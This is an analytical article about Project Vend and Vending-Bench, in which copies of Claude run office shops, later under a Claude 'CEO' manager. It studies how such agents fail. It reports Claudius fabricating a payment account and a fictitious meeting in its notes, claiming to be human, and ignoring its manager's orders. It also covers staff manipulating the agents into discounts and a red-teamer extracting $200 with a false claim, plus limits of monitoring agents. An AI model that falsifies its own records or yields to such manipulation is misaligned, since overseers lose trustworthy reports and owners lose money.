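# Shops and small businesses run by manager and worker copies of one AI model

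## How Claude ran an office shop alone

Since early 2025, AI programs have run a handful of real shops. They pick the stock, set the prices, answer customers and try to make a profit, while people do the physical work. The best-known of these shops come from Anthropic and Andon Labs, working together. Anthropic makes the AI called Claude; former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, according to PC Gamer. Andon Labs tests how well AI programs work by themselves, mostly for AI developers. According to AI Engineer's short company profile, *Andon Labs*, Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg started the firm under another name in 2023, and Axel Backlund joined later as a co-founder. The companies' experiment, Project Vend, began with one Claude shopkeeper and one small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They later added a second Claude as the shopkeeper's chief executive.

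A *model* is a trained AI system, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose internal numbers, called weights, stay fixed once training ends. Its owner can run many sessions of it at the same time. Each session is a *copy* (engineers also say "instance") with the same weights as every other copy but its own instructions and history. A copy is called an *agent* when it works through many steps with tools such as web search or a price list. Two copies can behave quite differently in a day's work if one has spent the morning reading complaints and the other has been reading invoices.

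### The simulation that came first

Before the fridge, Andon Labs built a simulated vending machine. The company had been building tests of dangerous capabilities, with Anthropic among its early customers, and one capability that worried its founders was gathering money over long periods. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) dates the idea to 2024, when most tests asked an AI a single question and marked the answer. Running a whole business seemed too hard for the models of the time, but running a vending machine seemed about right. Backlund gave another reason in *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution: people walk past even a badly run machine, whereas a new web shop may never get a visitor.

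*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test published in February 2025, gave an agent $500 to run a vending machine and charged it $2 a day for the location. The agent had to find wholesalers, email them orders, set prices and keep the machine full. It could not do the physical work itself, so it instructed a sub-agent, a second program with tools for stocking the machine and collecting cash. GPT-4o, a different company's model, wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula cut sales when prices rose. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock.

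A model's *context window* is the most text it can take into account at one time. In most of the simulated runs, the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, while a full run used around 25 million. Anything older was lost unless the agent had written it down, so Backlund and Petersson gave it a scratchpad and two searchable stores for notes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,217.93 over five runs. One human, who worked on the same task for five hours with no preparation, reached $844.05. But Sonnet's results varied widely. In its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476, and every model had runs that failed.

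Backlund and Petersson could see why because they had the *log*, the record of an agent's messages, written reasoning, notes and tool calls. The usual trouble was small. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had come, and the sub-agent reported an error when told to stock them. A person would have looked again in the afternoon. Several agents instead treated the error as a crisis. In one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving the account, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. (The simulation had no FBI to answer.)

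In these logs, Sonnet delegated jobs to a sub-agent and often questioned it afterwards to find out what it had actually done, while other models mostly gave orders without following up. In its best run, Sonnet mistakenly ordered new goods when the machine ran low, although the storeroom still held stock.

If a copy breaks down because its context window has filled with its own confused messages, a supervisor copy with a clean history should see the problem at once. Backlund and Petersson tested the simplest version of this explanation, that models fail when their memory fills, and found little support for it. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and across nine models the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. But nine averages are too few to settle the question, and in the same study GPT-4o mini did worse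 when it had more memory. Backlund later took the opposite view in a second podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, where he described models crashing on very full context windows as almost the main lesson of the first benchmark. The cause was still unresolved when the work moved into a real office.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the simulation, which runs for a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) places that version, and another in which agents compete, in a growing family of simulated shops.

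### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The founders wanted to try their simulated shop in the real world. A public spot would have risked vandalism, so they asked Anthropic, whose staff gave them space. Petersson told Latent Space that the first version took about three days to build because the code was nearly the same, with the simulated parts replaced. The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

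Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month, in what the company later called phase one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a chart of the shop's net worth that runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The companies called the shopkeeper Claudius. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that it got its own name because it was one long-running agent with a memory, unlike the Claude anyone can open a fresh chat with, and it felt to its makers like a character of its own.

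A general-purpose model became a shopkeeper mostly through its *system prompt*, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts work. Under these instructions, the copy owned a vending machine and was to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It should not order much more than the machine and storeroom could hold, and it could hire people at Andon Labs by the hour for physical work. Nobody retrained the model for the job. Its *role* consisted entirely of instructions, tools and a place in the organisation, as did the later manager's.

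Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout, write notes to itself and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat system. It also had an email tool for ordering goods and asking for labour. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window. The software around a model, meaning its tools, memory and permissions, is called *scaffolding*.

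Claudius decided what to sell, what to charge, when to restock and how to answer people. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge. They also played the wholesaler, though nobody told Claudius this, and its email tool could not send real email. The money was a figure in Andon Labs' own database. Backlund said that by August 2025 the staff joined in whenever an agent wanted to make a big purchase, and that they would have turned down something like a $6,000 titanium cube. Claudius worked alone in the sense that no other AI checked its decisions, but those decisions still went through people before they affected the outside world.

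The chat changed the business more than anything else. The founders had expected Claudius to work like a data analyst, noticing which snacks sold and trying a few alternatives. They hadn't planned for special orders, but customers placed them anyway, and Claudius got them whatever they asked for. It acted as an assistant, though Petersson told Latent Space that he had wanted an entrepreneur, one that might stock an item if five other people also asked for it.

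Those customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them immediately tried to make the shopkeeper misbehave. Willison, a software developer, wrote in his comment *Project Vend* that gullibility was his first worry when he read about the set-up. Opinions differ, even within Andon Labs, on how much the employees' attempts spoil the experiment. Petersson thought an AI laboratory's office was probably less realistic than the simulation. Backlund doubted this, because people will try to trick any AI that offers them a chat window. Backlund's view seems the safer one to plan on for a shop that takes orders by chat.

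### The mistakes, and what it would take to catch them

Claudius was good at some of the work. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. When an employee suggested taking advance orders, it set up a "Custom Concierge" service. It also refused to supply harmful items. TIME, which had early access to the research, reports that these included methamphetamine. But over the month the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

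Anthropic attributes the steepest drop in the shop's value to a purchase of tungsten cubes. One employee asked for a cube of the heavy metal as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius ordered about 40. It had quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and it sold most of them at a loss. This kind of mistake is the easiest to catch, because a manager, or even a line of ordinary code, only needs the authority to hold a sale until it has both the purchase price and the selling price.

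Discounts are a harder problem. Customers talked Claudius into many discount codes, then used them to lower prices it had already quoted. Kevin Troy of Anthropic told TIME that appeals to fairness worked especially well, such as when customers complained that a colleague had a code and they did not. Claudius also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. A single small discount for a friendly customer can look sensible, but the discounts add up to a harmful total, so a manager would have to review them all together. It would also have to resist appeals to fairness, which is harder when it has had the same training as the worker.

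A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. The shop passed up as much as $85, less delivery and labour. Because there was no sale, a manager who read only the accounts would never know about the missed profit. The accounts wouldn't show profit lost to timid pricing either. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, when Sumo Citrus went from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it held the same drink for free.

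For a time, Claudius also made up the details of an account on Venmo, a payment app, and told customers to pay into it. A second agent can't catch this kind of error by judgment alone. It has to compare the account with the real one, and a manager that asks the worker for the details will get the invented ones back. Showing the correct account on the checkout screen would be simpler than having a second agent check it.

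The last of these failures is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to manage an AI by talking to it. An employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when staff made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed warmly and, after more discussion, announced a plan to stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A manager that sends advice would presumably have failed in the same way unless it kept checking. Taking away the tool that creates the codes would have been more reliable.

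Anthropic gave two explanations for all this. One was poor scaffolding, since Claudius needed better search, firmer prompts and a system for keeping track of customers. The other was training. Anthropic's researchers speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made the shopkeeper far too ready to grant requests. The difference matters for a shop with a manager, because better tools and a firmer prompt can make one copy read accounts more carefully than another, but every copy, including the manager, shares the habits learned in training. Phase one had one shopkeeper, one set of tools and no comparison run, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

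It is also old, since Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Petersson says that six months after the start the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. He now doubts that humans could do much better. He is a founder talking about his own product, but his account fits with the general improvement in models since then. The mistakes above are best read as a list of things to test for.

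### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that an AI cannot wear clothes, and Claudius sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

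Claudius found a way out when it worked out that it was April Fool's Day. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff explained that somebody had altered it as a joke. Claudius told its customers this story and went back to normal. Petersson says the whole episode lasted more than 36 hours. Anthropic does not know what triggered it, but concedes that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, Claudius believed it was using email when it was using Slack.

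Two details matter for supervision. First, according to Petersson in The Cognitive Revolution, the human persona began in an exchange with Backlund and spread to the conversations Claudius was having with customers at the same time. Second, the false meeting was in the notes, so a supervisor who was short of time and relied on them for a summary would have read a calm and complete account of a meeting that never happened.

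### Fifty thousand dollars of credit for a thousand

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several companies, with more than $14,000 in total sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. In the report's worst case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the one in the first shop, had declared a "Happy Hour" and was selling everything for $1.

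A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark saw nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, "Ben", asked for 1,000 of those for $1,000. The agent at first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. When Ben told it to do the sum properly, it worked out that 1,000 credits of $50 each meant $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It called this an incredible business investment. Moments later it let Ben pay the $1,000 out of his new credit and took off another $13 for his other Happy Hour orders, which left him with $48,987 to spend. Andon Labs reports a direct loss of $49,000, which is that remaining credit plus the $13 of orders.

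The agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It sent Andon Labs an urgent message only after somebody asked whether the Happy Hour made financial sense. In the message, it estimated that the promised goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It also listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash, although it had already let him pay that sum with credit. It then cancelled orders from the Happy Hour. The losses were mostly on paper because Andon Labs kept a person in charge of the final purchasing step.

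At a customer's request, the agent had been putting a "trust" score and a "business" score at the top of every message. Ben got ten out of ten on both. Andon Labs observes that the agent seemed to focus far more on these scores than on profit, so a customer had in effect given it a new goal. The firm also found that a reminder about profit, from its own staff or a well-meaning customer, could get an agent to focus on profit again. This is probably the best argument in the *Safety Report* for giving a shopkeeper a manager, because a manager could give such reminders all day.

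It is not known whether this agent already had a manager. One of Andon Labs' deployments at the time had two agents for daily operations and a third acting as chief executive. The Happy Hour excerpts show no manager, and the agent took its alarm to Andon Labs. The excerpts label it only "Agent (Claude 4 Sonnet)", which is weak evidence either way, because an agent with the same label signs an email as "Operations Agent" in another excerpt. Happy Hour therefore shows how badly a Claude worker could misjudge a deal in mid-2025, but it doesn't show that a Claude manager missed the error or that a manager would have helped.

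### What a second copy could add

Andon Labs responded to the giveaways by adding another agent, a chief executive that also ran on Claude and had orders to put profit first. Anthropic had already warned, in its account of the first shop, that many agents running on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, and that one odd failure can set off others.

Anyone who sets up or evaluates a business like this needs to know whether the manager catches the worker's mistakes. Suppose the worker is about to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and a manager with the same weights reads the message in time. The manager may stop the sale, or it may also think the sale is a good idea. If it has the chance to stop the mistake and doesn't, the two have made a *shared error*, and the owner has paid for a review that didn't help.

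The other question is whether different jobs give copies of one model different aims. A worker told to look after customers and a manager told to protect the profit margin will certainly sound different. They have *diverging aims* only if the difference lasts and affects what they choose when the two goals conflict, for instance when a customer appeals for sympathy and asks for a free bag of chips.

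## Giving the shopkeeper a manager from the same model

The two companies added the chief executive during a wider overhaul of the shop in 2025. They also changed the shopkeeper's model, gave it better tools, reorganised how it held conversations and opened more shops. Anthropic calls all of this phase two and published its account in December 2025.

### A newer model with better tools

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic revised the shopkeeper's instructions based on the first experiment. It again did no special training, and it added no new classifiers, which are separate programs that screen messages for manipulation attempts.

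Several of the new tools addressed specific failures in the first shop. The stock list now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which it had failed to look up before selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A web browser let it check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites. Payment links let it collect money before placing an order, so a customer who requested something expensive as a joke had to pay for it first. Claudius could also set itself reminders and send feedback forms.

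The shop also got a customer relationship management system, a database for tracking customers, suppliers and orders. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, says in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a member of his team tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming that Claudius had already committed to a discount. The system addressed this weakness, which better judgment could not have fixed because the only defence was to look up what Claudius had promised.

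Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs had also given its agents background on the person they were chatting with, because the machines had become a social thing and a shopkeeper that remembered people was more fun. This may not help a shopkeeper that already has trouble saying no.

Anthropic deliberately withheld a payment tool so that Claudius still had to go through a person before buying anything. In November 2025 CBS News reported that people were reviewing its purchase requests and stepping in when it got stuck.

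Meanwhile the business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", grew to three cities, with a second machine in San Francisco and new shops in New York and London. Anthropic opened the new shops because staff outside San Francisco felt left out. It admits that the business was an odd candidate for expansion, since it could not yet reliably make a profit.

### Several branches of one shopkeeper

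In the first shop, a single running agent handled every conversation. Backlund told Latent Space that this stopped working because new messages arrived in random order across perhaps ten open Slack threads. The agent had to jump between one customer's order and supplier research for another, and customers got very poor service.

Andon Labs therefore split Claudius into parallel branches. Each branch followed its own thread and kept that thread's details in its context window, but all the branches shared some memory so that customers still felt they were talking to one shopkeeper. Even without a manager, the shop would have been running several copies of one model.

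Branches should limit a problem from the first shop, where the belief that Claudius was human began in one conversation and spread to the rest. A confused branch has fewer ways to confuse the others, though it can still do so through the shared memory. But branches also make a false claim about an earlier promise harder to spot, because the branch that hears the claim may never have seen the conversation in which the promise was supposedly made. It can check the claim only against what was saved in the shared memory or the customer records. Backlund did not say how much the branches shared, or whether the manager had branches too.

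### A boss with orders to care about money

Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs added a manager because Claudius wasn't putting the finances first. The second agent was meant to keep track of Claudius, and Andon Labs prompted it "super hard to be super capitalistic". In August 2025, Backlund had told The Cognitive Revolution that the prompt instructed the chief executive to build a vending empire and behave like an "evil, super efficient CEO". The agent was named Seymour Cash after a chaotic staff vote.

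Anthropic describes the purpose in milder terms, saying it wanted to put Claudius under more pressure to perform and make it less quick to give out discounts and free items.

This remedy is somewhat odd, because Anthropic had already told Claudius in the prompt for the first shop to make profits, and Seymour's main instruction repeated this more forcefully. Petersson also blamed the giveaways on training, and the new agent had the same training.

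It was still reasonable to try adding a manager, even apart from the steady reminders about profit. A manager hears most customers' pleas second-hand, which might make them easier to refuse. And if the worker has to ask before giving something away, one of the two has a chance to work out the cost first.

Seymour had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a method many companies use to turn broad goals into measurable ones. Anthropic gives two example targets, which are to sell 100 items this week and to make no sales at a loss. An agent given only the first could easily meet it by making the items nearly free, and an agent given only the second could meet it by selling nothing. Setting both targets is much safer, though an agent could still meet them by selling 100 items for one cent more than each cost.

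Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel set up for the agents, where the two also discussed strategy. The founders could easily monitor them by reading the channel. Backlund told Latent Space that having everything there helped a lot, though he thought the team was probably still missing some things.

In a message that Anthropic published, Seymour told Claudius that all financial decisions need the CEO's approval and that nothing may sell below a 50% margin. Anthropic does not say whether these rules came from Seymour's system prompt or Seymour made them up, or whether any software enforced them. Claudius may have been unable to change a price without approval, or it may only have been told to ask.

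A few incidents suggest that much of the CEO's oversight depended on Claudius remembering to ask for approval. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. Claudius mentioned that the plan would need CEO approval anyway only after a second employee objected that it had no authority to hire anyone. Nearly every decision in a shop is financial. If the worker chooses which ones to send to the manager, the manager reviews only those the worker already thinks are worth asking about.

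A later incident shows the same difference between ordering an agent not to do something and having software prevent it. By the time of the founders' 2026 interview with Latent Space, the agents could buy from sites such as Amazon by operating a browser. Seymour told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it instead. Claudius had already started the checkout, did not read the message in time, and cheerfully reported that it had just placed the order. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. A shared purchasing tool that let only one agent check out at a time would have prevented the mix-up.

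Graham described the relationship differently, telling CBS News that Seymour and Claudius negotiate until they settle on a price to offer the employee. Negotiation is a weaker check than approval, because a negotiator is expected to compromise, while a manager with a veto can simply refuse. Claudius had also just been talking to the customer, so Seymour would often hear the customer's case from an agent inclined to grant it. Both descriptions may be accurate for different months, since the companies kept changing the set-up.

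The table sets out how the two jobs differed while phase two was running in 2025.

| | Claudius, the worker | Seymour Cash, the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 | The same model |
| Training for the job | None | None |
| Instructions | Run the shop at a profit and serve customers | Put profit first, build an empire, keep Claudius in check |
| Tools | Customer records, stock list with purchase costs, browser, payment links, forms, reminders | Targets tool; Anthropic does not say which of Claudius's tools it shared |
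| Information | Customer conversations, supplier research, purchase costs | Claudius's reports and some direct contact with staff; direct access to sales and cost records unstated |
| Authority | Find goods, quote prices and sell, with CEO approval for financial decisions | Set targets, and approve or refuse Claudius's requests |
| Human check | People reviewed purchases | The same review applied to purchases it had approved |

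### What Seymour could see for itself

Interpreting a manager's failures requires knowing what information it had. Suppose Claudius writes that a loyal customer was promised a discount, and Seymour approves it. If Seymour could have opened the old conversation but didn't, or read it and agreed anyway, the two copies share the error. If Seymour had only Claudius's sentence, a human manager or a completely different model might well have approved the discount too. In that case, the remedy is to give the manager access to the records, and changing the model would achieve little.

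The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's diagram of the new arrangement, in which Seymour sits at the top with Slack links to Claudius, the merchandise agent Clothius and the human staff. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, Seymour replied directly and listed two suppliers, with a price per pound for one of them. Readers can't tell from the message whether Seymour did this research itself or passed on Claudius's, which makes it hard to judge the manager by its messages.

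Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) also describes a deployment with an AI chief executive. The report doesn't name the host company, but the structure matches Anthropic's shop, and excerpts from both the chief executive and the operations agent are labelled Claude 4 Sonnet. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the operations agent said it was starting its research and, in the same message, predicted more than $500 a month in recurring income at "zero risk". The chief executive replied with lavish praise and repeated both claims.

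Nobody had yet contacted the gym. The operations agent had promised a proposal within two hours, so the $500 figure was a guess made before the research that might have supported it. Once the manager had repeated it, the guess looked like a number that two agents had agreed on. A useful manager would have asked where the figure came from. The manager could have done so in this case without access to any records, because the worker's own message showed that the research was still to come. The harm was small, since the excerpt shows no money being spent.

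The same report shows that the manager couldn't pay refunds itself; staff at Andon Labs paid them by hand. During one stretch when customers were asking for refunds and the staff did not answer, the manager filled its records with notes and tasks about the delay.

Separately from the chief executive, Andon Labs ran oversight agents that read the shop agents' messages as they came in and reported clear misbehaviour. To save money, these agents saw only short, overlapping stretches of the record, and Andon Labs concedes that they often had too little context to tell whether an agent was being truthful. The firm also occasionally had a reasoning model search much longer stretches for trouble. An owner who copies Seymour's job without deciding what the manager may read will probably have the same problem as the short-window monitors. At a minimum, the log should record what the manager could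 see each time it approved something.

### One status message, checked against a calculator

Anthropic published one of Seymour's status messages to Claudius in full. Seymour congratulates Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, or 208% of target, and then turns to the "Q3 Mission". The shop has reached $2,649.20, or 17.7%, of its $15,000 revenue target for the quarter, and Seymour gives the gap as $12,287.25. The two rules on approval and margins come next. The only priority listed is to watch quotes for tungsten "for urgent service recovery", and Seymour ends by urging Claudius to build the empire.

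Seymour got the gap wrong by $63.55, since $15,000 minus $2,649.20 is $12,350.80. The percentage is right for the revenue stated. The gap would be right if revenue had reached $2,712.75, so Seymour may have mixed figures from two different times, or it may just have subtracted badly. An error this small would not have changed any decision, but the message was mainly meant to report numbers, and ordinary software subtracts correctly every time. Software should calculate a shop's totals from its sales records, and the manager should write only the commentary.

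The slip matters less than the message's use of revenue to measure success and its lack of any figure for costs or profit. The designers had created Seymour to protect profit, which can fall while revenue rises. Selling forty tungsten cubes below cost, for example, would have counted as a very good day by revenue despite the loss. Claudius could not have learned from the message whether the day had made any money.

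The target looks ambitious, since Seymour wanted to sell in one quarter roughly what all of Andon Labs' machines together had sold by late August 2025. The day's figures imply a daily target of about $197. At that rate the remaining $12,350.80 would take around 63 days, but the message doesn't include the number of days left, which is the first thing a manager would need to judge whether the shop was on course.

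Seymour's 50% margin rule is ambiguous. In retail, a 50% margin usually means that half of the selling price is left after paying for the goods, so an item that costs $15 must sell for at least $30. Many people also use the word loosely for a markup on cost, which would let the same item sell for $22.50. Seymour doesn't say which it means. Either version would have blocked the sale of cubes at a loss, provided that Claudius looked up the cost, but a minimum price would not have saved the Irn-Bru sale, which Claudius missed because it didn't pursue a good offer.

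The shop's sales figures suggest that some items sold below the price floor. The Decoder reads Anthropic's product chart as showing a margin of over 40% on branded stress balls, the best seller, and a loss of 50% on each branded hat. Anthropic isn't entirely sure why the hats sold for so little. The figures cover every machine and may include sales from before the rule existed, so they don't prove that anyone broke it. But they make it unlikely that software blocked every low price throughout the period.

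"Service recovery" is a customer-service term for making amends after something has gone wrong, so the one task Seymour picked out for Claudius that day was to put things right for a customer. That may have been sensible business, but Claudius had never needed a manager to remind it of that kind of concern.

### Too many changes to credit the manager

The shop did better in phase two, but it is unclear whether Seymour helped, because so much else changed at around the same time. Anthropic added new models, new tools, firmer prompts, more sites and a manager within months of each other. It says that there was no completely clean line between the phases and that it kept revising the set-up throughout. Its staff, who were the customers, also gradually grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

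The available dates are weak evidence against crediting the manager with the shop's improvement. The status message refers to the third quarter and gives revenue to date, so Seymour was at work some time between July and September 2025, if the shop used ordinary calendar quarters. According to The Decoder's description of the weekly profit chart, steady profits began only in October. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. It does not say when the shop switched to the new model, but the switch could explain the improvement at least as well as a manager who had already been in place for some time. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

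To measure what a manager adds, someone would have to run two shops with the same model, tools and prompts, and give only one of them a manager. Anthropic was fairly well placed to try this because it had machines in three cities, though the offices differ and their staff would talk to each other. Its report describes no such comparison. Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that Andon Labs had not explored these arrangements enough, and that it had only an intuition that the pairing did not work with the earlier models. By then the two agents' jobs had become more distinct. Seymour was running new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, while Claudius handled everyday requests. Claudius also needed less supervision because it had become better at avoiding prices that were too low.

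## Counting what the manager caught and what it let through

Anthropic gave Seymour Cash the job of cutting down on favours to customers. According to Anthropic's account of phase two, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half after Seymour arrived, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to go easy on a customer, but it approved about eight times as many.

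An owner who saw only the discount figure would probably keep Seymour on, but the refund figure is a reason not to. None of the six numbers is an amount of money, so working out what they imply takes some arithmetic.

### More than 800 approvals

Seymour approved eight requests for each one it refused, or about 89% of them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800 and handled more than 900 altogether.

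A high approval rate is a fault only if many of the approved requests were bad, and the published figures don't show how many were. Suppose, in round numbers, that Seymour refused 100 requests and approved 800. If only 90 of the 900 were bad ideas, Seymour could have refused all of them, which would make it an excellent manager that was slightly too strict. If half were bad, Seymour let through at least 350 bad requests, even if every refusal was right.

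The first explanation is hard to believe given what Andon Labs had seen of its agents. Its August 2025 report lists giving discounts against explicit instructions as a common mistake and calls all its agents very sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. A worker like that probably sends its manager many bad requests. Backlund also told Latent Space that Seymour began strict and then let Claudius argue it into exceptions, so Seymour may have refused often in its first weeks and seldom afterwards, a change the overall rate wouldn't show.

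The overall approval rate also doesn't explain why discounts fell by 80%, since refusing one request in nine, across all kinds of favour, would cut favours by only about 11%. Either Seymour refused discounts far more often than other requests, or most of the fall had another cause. Claudius may have stopped asking once it had to write to a superior and wait, which would be a real benefit of having even a lenient manager. But customers may also have asked for fewer discounts. Anthropic says that better prompts helped to curb Claudius's unwise discounts, and if they caused most of the fall, Seymour deserves little credit for it.

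The figures are also hard to interpret because they are counts, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sales the business made in each period. The business was adding machines and cities at the time. If sales doubled between the periods compared, then discounts per sale fell by 90%, refunds per sale rose by only half, and store credits per sale did not change. Seymour would look better in that case, but nobody outside the two companies can check whether sales doubled.

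### What a refund costs compared with a discount

The table uses a made-up item that costs the shop $10 and normally sells for $20. It shows what the shop earns if it gives the customer various kinds of help.

| Illustrative case | Money the shop keeps | Cost of goods handed over | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| 25% discount | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| Full refund, and the customer keeps the item | $0 | $10 | −$10 |
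| $20 store credit after a full-price sale, later spent on a second identical item | $20 | $20 | $0 |

The discount costs the shop $5 of profit and the refund costs it $20, so one needless refund cancels the savings from preventing four discounts. A shop that gave 100 discounts and 10 refunds might, under a new manager, give 20 discounts and 30 refunds, the same proportional changes as in Anthropic's shop. It would save $400 by preventing 80 discounts and lose $400 on the 20 extra refunds, so its profit would not change. If it had started with more refunds and the same number of discounts, it would be worse off. Anthropic has not published the starting numbers, so the percentages could describe a gain or a loss.

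Even the $400 figure overstates the manager's saving, because it assumes that every customer who was refused a discount paid full price. Some would have walked away, and a discounted sale of this item still earns $5. Refusing the discount only makes the shop more money if at least half of those customers buy anyway. On the tungsten cubes that Claudius was selling below cost, however, the shop avoided a loss whenever a customer walked away.

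Store credit is harder to price. The customer in the table gets two items for the price of one, but some people never spend their credit, and others spend it on something they would have bought anyway. The count also leaves out size. One Claude agent sold $50,000 of credit for $1,000 in a single order during its Happy Hour.

Some refunds are correct, and a manager would be wrong to refuse one for an order that never arrived. Refunds may also have risen for a reason unconnected with Seymour. With the new payment links, customers paid before Claudius ordered anything, so the shop had to return their money if the order fell through. In the first shop, a customer who had not yet paid could drop the request without needing a refund. Anthropic does not break the refunds down by cause, but it says that refunds and credits both meant giving up the revenue entirely, and it describes them as replacing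 discounts.

Seymour's 50% margin rule may have encouraged that substitution. By the usual retail definition, the invented item has a margin of exactly 50%, and a 25% discount would cut it to 33%. The rule therefore forbids the discount, but it does not cover refunds or credit. Two agents that both wanted to please a complaining customer could follow the rule and still refund the full price. An owner who wants to prevent this needs one weekly limit that covers discounts, refunds, credit and anything else the shop gives up.

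### Four things that can happen to an error

Tracking what happened to each error is more useful than counting approvals and refusals, which mixes good decisions with bad ones. An error is *caught* if the worker proposes something harmful and the manager stops it. It is *passed* if the manager has the chance to stop it but lets it go ahead, which makes it a shared error. It is *replaced* if the manager blocks one harmful action and the shop takes another instead. It is *added* if the manager makes an error that the worker had not made.

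The 100 or more refusals are the best evidence that Seymour caught anything. Some of them may belong under added errors, since a refusal can deny a customer money the shop owed. The approvals contain an unknown number of passed errors. The move from discounts to refunds and credits looks like replacement, at least in part. Replacement is the hardest kind to notice from a dashboard because the figure the manager was told to improve does improve.

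Two incidents from phase two show how much the sorting depends on detail. In both, a person stepped in before any harm was done.

### Four hundred pounds of onions

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius whether it would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. According to Anthropic, neither Claudius nor Seymour saw a problem. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drew up terms. One supplier's bulk price was $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and a second supplier gave prices only on request. Seymour took the middle of the first supplier's range, $0.65, and priced 400 pounds at $260.

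Under Seymour's terms, the engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference in cash, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. Seymour planned to get exact quotes next and thought the same arrangement might work for other goods. Then another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law against trading contracts to sell onions later at a price fixed today. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

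The deal was also bad business, though people usually tell this as a story about an obscure law. The shop would not have bought or sold any onions. It would have taken on a bet about the January price without charging a fee. At $0.80 a pound it would have owed the engineer $60, and at $0.50 it would have received $60. If the price had doubled to $1.30, it would have owed $260, and its possible losses had no upper limit. The most it could have won was $260, if onions became free. The Decoder writes that the agents saw a clever hedge, but the hedge would have protected the engineer, who could count on paying $0.65, and left the shop with the risk.

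Many human managers of snack shops have never heard of the Onion Futures Act, so Seymour's failure to spot it is weak evidence about the dangers of having two copies of one model. Its failure to spot the free bet is stronger evidence. Seymour's main instruction was to put profit first, and it had issued a rule demanding a 50% margin, yet it approved a contract with no margin. It may also have made the proposal worse. The engineer had asked to buy onions at a fixed price, which a shop could have offered fairly safely by buying them early or locking in a price with the supplier. The version in which the shop holds no onions and pays the difference appears in Seymour's message, though Seymour may not have come up with it.

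The ban in the U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024) covers only contracts for future delivery of onions made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade". A board of trade is, roughly, an organised exchange, and an office Slack channel doesn't look much like one. Other rules on private bets about commodity prices might still have applied, and the shop was right to drop the plan. But Seymour's published reply shows no sign that it looked up the statute, which takes about a minute to read. Seymour followed the chat both in accepting the bad deal when someone proposed it and in dropping it when someone said it was illegal.

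### A security officer for $10 an hour

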